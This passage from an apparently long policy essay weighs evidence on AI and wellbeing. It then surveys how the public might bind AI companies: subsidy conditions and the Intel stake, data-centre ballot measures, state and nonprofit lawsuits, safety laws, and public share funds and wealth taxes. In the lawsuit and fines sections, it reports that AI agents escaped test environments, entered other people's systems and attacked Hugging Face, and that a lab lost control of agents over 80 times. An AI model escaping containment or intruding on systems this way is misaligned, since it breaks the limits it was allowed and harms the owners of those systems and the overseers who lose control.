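Wachter and colleagues say much less about what people gain. Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from medicine. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial in which more than 105,000 women had breast screening with either AI support or the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives, because some of the extra ones might never have caused trouble, but the result still belongs in an account of AI and wellbeing.

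But it is a specialised system and has little in common with a chatbot except the name "AI". A government that wants to subsidise wellbeing could reasonably fund one without the other.

Chatbots may also help people who are ill. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a therapy chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by about 51% on average, a much larger improvement than in the comparison group, which was on a waiting list. The trial therefore shows that Therabot was better than no treatment, but not that it was as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, which an ordinary chatbot company doesn't do.

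Even a chatbot that is only better than nothing can help the many people who have no other support. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports on an Ipsos survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed personal matters with a chatbot, and 68% said it was easy to talk to friends about such things. For the other third or so, a chatbot may not be replacing anybody.

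AI also saves time. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, those who used ChatGPT to prepare lessons spent 25 minutes (31%) less on it each week, and their lesson plans were just as good. That is about 16 hours over a 39-week school year. Whether this makes teachers happier depends on whether they keep the time or their schools give them other work to fill it.

### Predicting a product's effect before launch

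The evidence supports Wachter and colleagues most strongly on competence, though only for some uses. People who have AI do a task for them tend to learn less from it. Good short-term evidence shows that AI flattery affects people's judgement, but the evidence that AI companions cause loneliness is weak. Their claim holds up well as a list of risks that a government should check. The evidence does not support a claim that AI makes people less happy on balance, because almost none of these studies measured life satisfaction and several found benefits.

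The same gap would make it hard for a company to give the predictions Mittelstadt and Wachter ask for. A tutoring company could cite the Sierra Leone trial and predict a gain in mathematics of 0.26 standard deviations. But the margin of error in that trial runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so even an exact repeat in the same schools might produce almost no gain or nearly twice as much. If pupils used the product mainly to get answers, the Turkish trial suggests that it might do harm. The company would also have to estimate how any change in marks would affect pupils' happiness.

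A product's popularity is a poor substitute for a trial of its effect on wellbeing. In an analysis in the 2026 *World Happiness Report*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that people who stay off Facebook for a month become happier and less anxious. Yet they would want about $85 to stay off it for another month, as Hautau (2026) reports in *Social media use is tied to well-being*. If AI companions work in a similar way, a company could have millions of loyal users whom its product makes slightly unhappy.

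People also don't use products as described in the plan. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports a study of the chatbot service Character.AI in which 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Products change too. Google replaced the model in the Sierra Leone trial with a newer one after six weeks, so even the researchers who ran the trial can't say exactly which version of Gemini the result applies to.

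A company with a narrow product can forecast its effects more precisely. The makers of Flourish could tell a university roughly how six weeks of using their app would affect its students' loneliness, because they have tested it on 486 similar students and measured the outcome they want to improve. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable trial, and people will use its product in many different ways. Today it could honestly tell a government only that some people will be better off and others worse off.

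## How the public could make demands that bind

Wachter and colleagues complain that technology law mostly limits harm and seldom requires a benefit. The same is true of most of the ways people can currently force an AI company to do something. Voters can keep a data centre out of their town, an attorney general can sue over dangerous testing, and the European Commission can fine a company that ignores a safety rule, but none of them can order a company to benefit anyone. To get a benefit, a government has to collect tax, own shares, or bargain for the benefit before it hands over money.

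### Conditions on subsidies

The US government easily dropped the conditions on its largest CHIPS Act subsidy. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion for chip factories. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the department would pay as Intel finished construction or reached production targets. Intel also had to follow certain workforce policies and, if a project did well enough, share some of its cash flow with the government.

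These conditions lasted nine months. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, lists what the two sides removed in August 2025: the milestones, the cash-flow share, and any workforce requirement that the law didn't already impose. It doesn't mention child care, but the child-care plan that large applicants had to submit was probably one of the workforce requirements.

The government got shares in Intel instead. Intel received $5.7 billion at once, issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department, and set aside another 159 million to release as the government pays for a separate defence programme. The two blocks of shares make up the 9.9% stake that Intel announced.

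Financially, the public has done well so far. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) values the stake at $27.1 billion on 1 December, about three times the $8.9 billion in the agreement. That figure includes all the shares Intel set aside, though, and Intel released only about 24 million of those in the first nine months of 2026. At $62.54 a share, the rest of the holding comes to

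(275 + 24) million × $62.54 = $18.7 billion,

which is still a large gain. It could also disappear, since Intel's share price has fallen by 56% since June.

The public is nominally a shareholder in Intel, but its government has given up most of the influence that shareholders normally have. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and no special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters.

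Intel agreed partly because it badly needed the money. According to board minutes in a shareholder's lawsuit, a Commerce Department official also warned that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The shareholder calls this extortion, while Intel and the department say the deal was legal. A company that doesn't need a grant, such as Anthropic, is harder to pressure with one. A government would have more influence over it through permits, electricity and access to customers.

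The old conditions were terms of a contract between Intel and the Commerce Department, and once both wanted to drop them, nobody else could easily object. A wellbeing condition in a contract would be just as easy to drop. But the restrictions in the CHIPS Act itself, such as those on expanding in certain foreign countries, survived the new deal, and the government may still demand its money back if Intel breaks them. Lawmakers who want a condition to last should write it into the law that creates the subsidy.

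The terms of the EU's gigafactory funding and Britain's Data Centre Covenant are sensible, but they concern computing and electricity. A company could meet them without knowing whether its product does people any good.

### Votes on data centres

Residents have been much more successful at saying no. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement that the local government hold public hearings before approving very large projects. Other trackers list as many as 47 measures but show the same pattern.

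The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the results. The article reports that at least six localities voted to ban construction. Many of the other measures cap a data centre's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days.

Some voters were harsher. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, voted two to one to ban data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier.

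Local opposition stopped 16 American data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports an estimated $64 billion in lost investment. Local governments denied seven of the projects and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. By comparison, Gartner's forecast of worldwide AI spending averages $675 billion a quarter. The $64 billion would have been spread over several years, and companies will presumably build some of the projects elsewhere.

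State and federal politicians have followed. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. The same month, a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The bill would only keep households from paying for those upgrades, but unlike a town's rules, it would apply across the whole country.

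A ban usually comes too late to stop a project that already has final approval, because state law often protects the developer's existing rights. A ban can also help companies that already have data centres. National Law Review points out that they face less competition when new capacity is harder to build, and may be able to charge higher rents.

Residents who turn a project away keep the water, land and quiet they already have. To get something new, they have to be willing to accept the data centre in return. They can gain a lot this way, as Loudoun County's property tax receipts show, but the offers elsewhere are smaller. Meta announced small grants for projects near its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*, and after the November votes an industry group announced a voluntary pledge on transparency and community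 investment.

A town can do little when a company breaks a voluntary pledge, but it can sue if the company breaks a signed development agreement, such as one that sets how much the company will pay towards a school each year. A town that has shown it can refuse a development is in a good position to insist on such an agreement. Towns are probably the easiest place to try something like Wachter and colleagues' bargain, because the people affected live nearby and can say what they want. But a town's agreement gives no say to anyone outside the town, and it does little about the danger of rogue agents, which can run on computers in another state.

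### What the courts can do

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want a judge to ban each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best current one. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and say the companies violate the state's policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access.

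The nonprofits use the warnings of company leaders much as Mittelstadt and Wachter do. Their complaint cites remarks by Amodei and Musk, and a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements matter in court because defendants often argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and a company can hardly argue that about a catastrophe it warned its investors of. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI is arguing it could not have foreseen the harm in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. The nonprofits' complaint also cites a California law that stops developers from defending themselves by saying the AI acted autonomously.

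But the nonprofits need to show that training today's models is illegal, and executives' predictions about future superintelligence don't show that. Relying on these warnings could also backfire, because if judges treat them as admissions, company lawyers will tell executives to stop speaking candidly.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must first show that they lost money or property. According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. It held that an organisation qualifies if it spends money responding to a practice that threatens a mission it already had. The cost of the lawsuit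 itself doesn't count, according to the ruling as quoted by the law firm GMSR. Public Citizen therefore needs to show, for example, that its staff dropped other projects to do work on AI other than preparing this case.

A judge may also think that the decision belongs to politicians. In 2025, a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed it was safe. The plaintiff recalls in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI called regulating AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. The San Francisco suit asks for more. The judge would have to halt the most advanced work of five companies, decide what counts as "more capable", and accept that companies in China would carry on. An order that only required secure test environments would be much easier to write and enforce.

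State attorneys general have an easier route because they don't need to show that they lost money. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

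California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of those incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would barely notice. But courts can count differently. In a case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. The method of counting could therefore matter far more than the amount per violation.

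Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, and the two sides spent the summer arguing about which court should hear it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI had enough reason to pause after the Hugging Face incident.

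Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading and endangering users. They want penalties, damages and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Hubinger says even Anthropic has no plan for ensuring that yet, so such an order might amount to a ban for now.

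No court has yet ruled against an AI company in these state cases. New Mexico's case against Meta is the most encouraging precedent for the states, because the judge added a $567 million order to abate the nuisance. Money to repair damage is the closest this kind of lawsuit comes to providing a benefit, and people who were never harmed have nothing to sue for, even if they helped pay for the technology.

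### Safety laws and fines

Legislatures can act before anyone gets hurt. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main duties that three American states impose on large frontier developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
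| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, New York's maximum equals about ten minutes of revenue and the EU's about eleven days.

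The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can inspect a model that Europeans use but not the experiment it escaped from.

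American state laws are weak in a different way, because the federal government may challenge them in court. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that more challenges may follow, since attempts to override state AI laws through Congress have failed. President Trump has ordered the department to create a task force to challenge these laws.

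These laws limit harm, and a company that complied with all of them would owe the public nothing more. But they make lawsuits easier to win, because a published safety framework is a promise that outsiders can compare with what the company does. California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, and such a case is easier to prove when the promises are specific.

### Public shares and taxes

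Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest American AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier*. That is roughly $20,000 per American. Paying out 3% of the fund's value a year would give each person about $620.

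This is a real benefit, and it could be proved without surveying chatbot users. It would also go to people who dislike AI or have lost work to it. But the companies would probably argue in court that the government was taking their property without compensation, and the payments would depend on share prices, which can fall quickly, as Intel's did.

The most serious objection concerns safety. Realtid reports that critics, including some who want stricter regulation, warn that a state that owns AI companies gains a financial reason to favour them. If the fund were worth $7 trillion and a rule lowered AI companies' share prices by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion. A government that feared extinction would have to accept that loss to slow the companies down. However, with half the votes at every large company, the public could insist on a slowdown unless its representatives promised to follow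 the board, as they did at Intel.

A public fund may also have trouble choosing its goal. The research firm Windfall Trust, quoted in Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*, notes that earning the most for citizens can conflict with building up a country's own AI industry. For example, the best investment might be a foreign company.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, would tax the owners instead. He proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He accepts the case for slowing AI down but doubts that companies or countries will manage it. He also thinks a few very wealthy people using AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI agents turning on their creators, so the tax is meant to limit power as well as share money. Basu doesn't propose a rate or a threshold, and his tax would apply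 to all the super-rich, including those whose wealth has nothing to do with AI.

California voters rejected a tax of this kind in November. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund healthcare, but 52% voted against it. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another public vote can undo the ban, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

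Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while a Stanford University study estimated that it might raise only about $30 billion. Billionaires who had already left took $540 billion with them, or 30% of the total, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. A 5% tax on the remaining $1.26 trillion or so would raise about $63 billion, so the Stanford estimate must allow for other losses too. A national tax would be harder to escape, which is one reason Governor Gavin Newsom preferred it.

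Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted higher tax rates for people with higher incomes. The defeat in California is therefore poor evidence that people don't want the rich to pay more.

### What people tell pollsters

Shared ownership looks very popular in polls. Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults in June and found that 69% supported "requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund". Support fell only to 64% when the question linked the policy to Sanders. Safety rules were even more popular, with 89% wanting companies to disclose the results of all internal safety testing and 81% willing to let the federal government block the release of any AI system it thought risky.

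People often agree with a proposal when they first hear it without any argument against it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) deals with this by giving people a short argument on each side before they choose, with no undecided option. Of the 79 economic policies in that survey, 61 still had more supporters than opponents. The dozen most popular led by at least 40 percentage points, or at least 70% to 30%.

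Measures such as retraining workers and compensating people who lose their jobs to AI were much more popular than taxes or public ownership. CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, also found strong support for holding AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. That is close to the Oxford view, although people seem to want help with work more than a share of the company. Two short arguments are also a mild test compared with a real campaign. The groups fighting California's wealth tax, for example, raised more than $333 million.

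Wording and location affect polls on data centres too. In a national Heatmap survey, 75% opposed data centre development in their communities. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 55% in Ohio opposed building them, and cites a Pew survey in which six in ten Americans would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area. All three polls found a majority, but the difference between 55% and 75% matters to a politician deciding whether to risk a fight. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

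### Whether the public can hold out

A £100 million subsidy costs each person in Britain about £1.50. Hardly anyone will spend an evening fighting over £1.50, but a company will pay lobbyists a great deal to keep £100 million. This is why many people doubt that the public can enforce anything against an industry, even when most voters agree.

Governments may also depend too much on AI money to fight the industry. Between January and August 2026, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital, about half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI. This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Business leaders know how much the state needs them. Before the vote on the wealth tax, some threatened to move their homes and even their companies out of California, Dolan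 and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. Both the governor and the governor-elect opposed the tax.

Yet California sued OpenAI less than two weeks after that election. Its voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who worries about the budget can't simply call off the case. The eight states that sued in October have much less AI investment to lose than California does.

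The votes on data centres are the best evidence against the claim that the public is too scattered. More than half the measures began with citizens' initiatives, and the campaigners won nearly everywhere. They estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Even if that estimate is several times too high, they were heavily outspent. But opponents of the wealth tax outspent its supporters by 10 to 1 and won.

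The two campaigns differed in what voters could see for themselves. Someone who lives next to a proposed data centre knows what is at stake and will meet the neighbours at the council meeting. A wealth tax is harder to judge, and Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* describes advertisements that called it a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. The AI Now Institute similarly recommends that campaigns start with material problems such as electricity bills, pollution and pay, which matter to people in both parties. It finds that warnings about existential risk often seem remote from daily life.

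A wellbeing condition looks more like the wealth tax than the data centre, because its benefits would be small for each person and hard to notice, and companies would have an obvious reason to oppose it. Its supporters would probably do better to start with a single town or public service, where the people who would benefit already know one another and can tell whether the company has done what it agreed to do.
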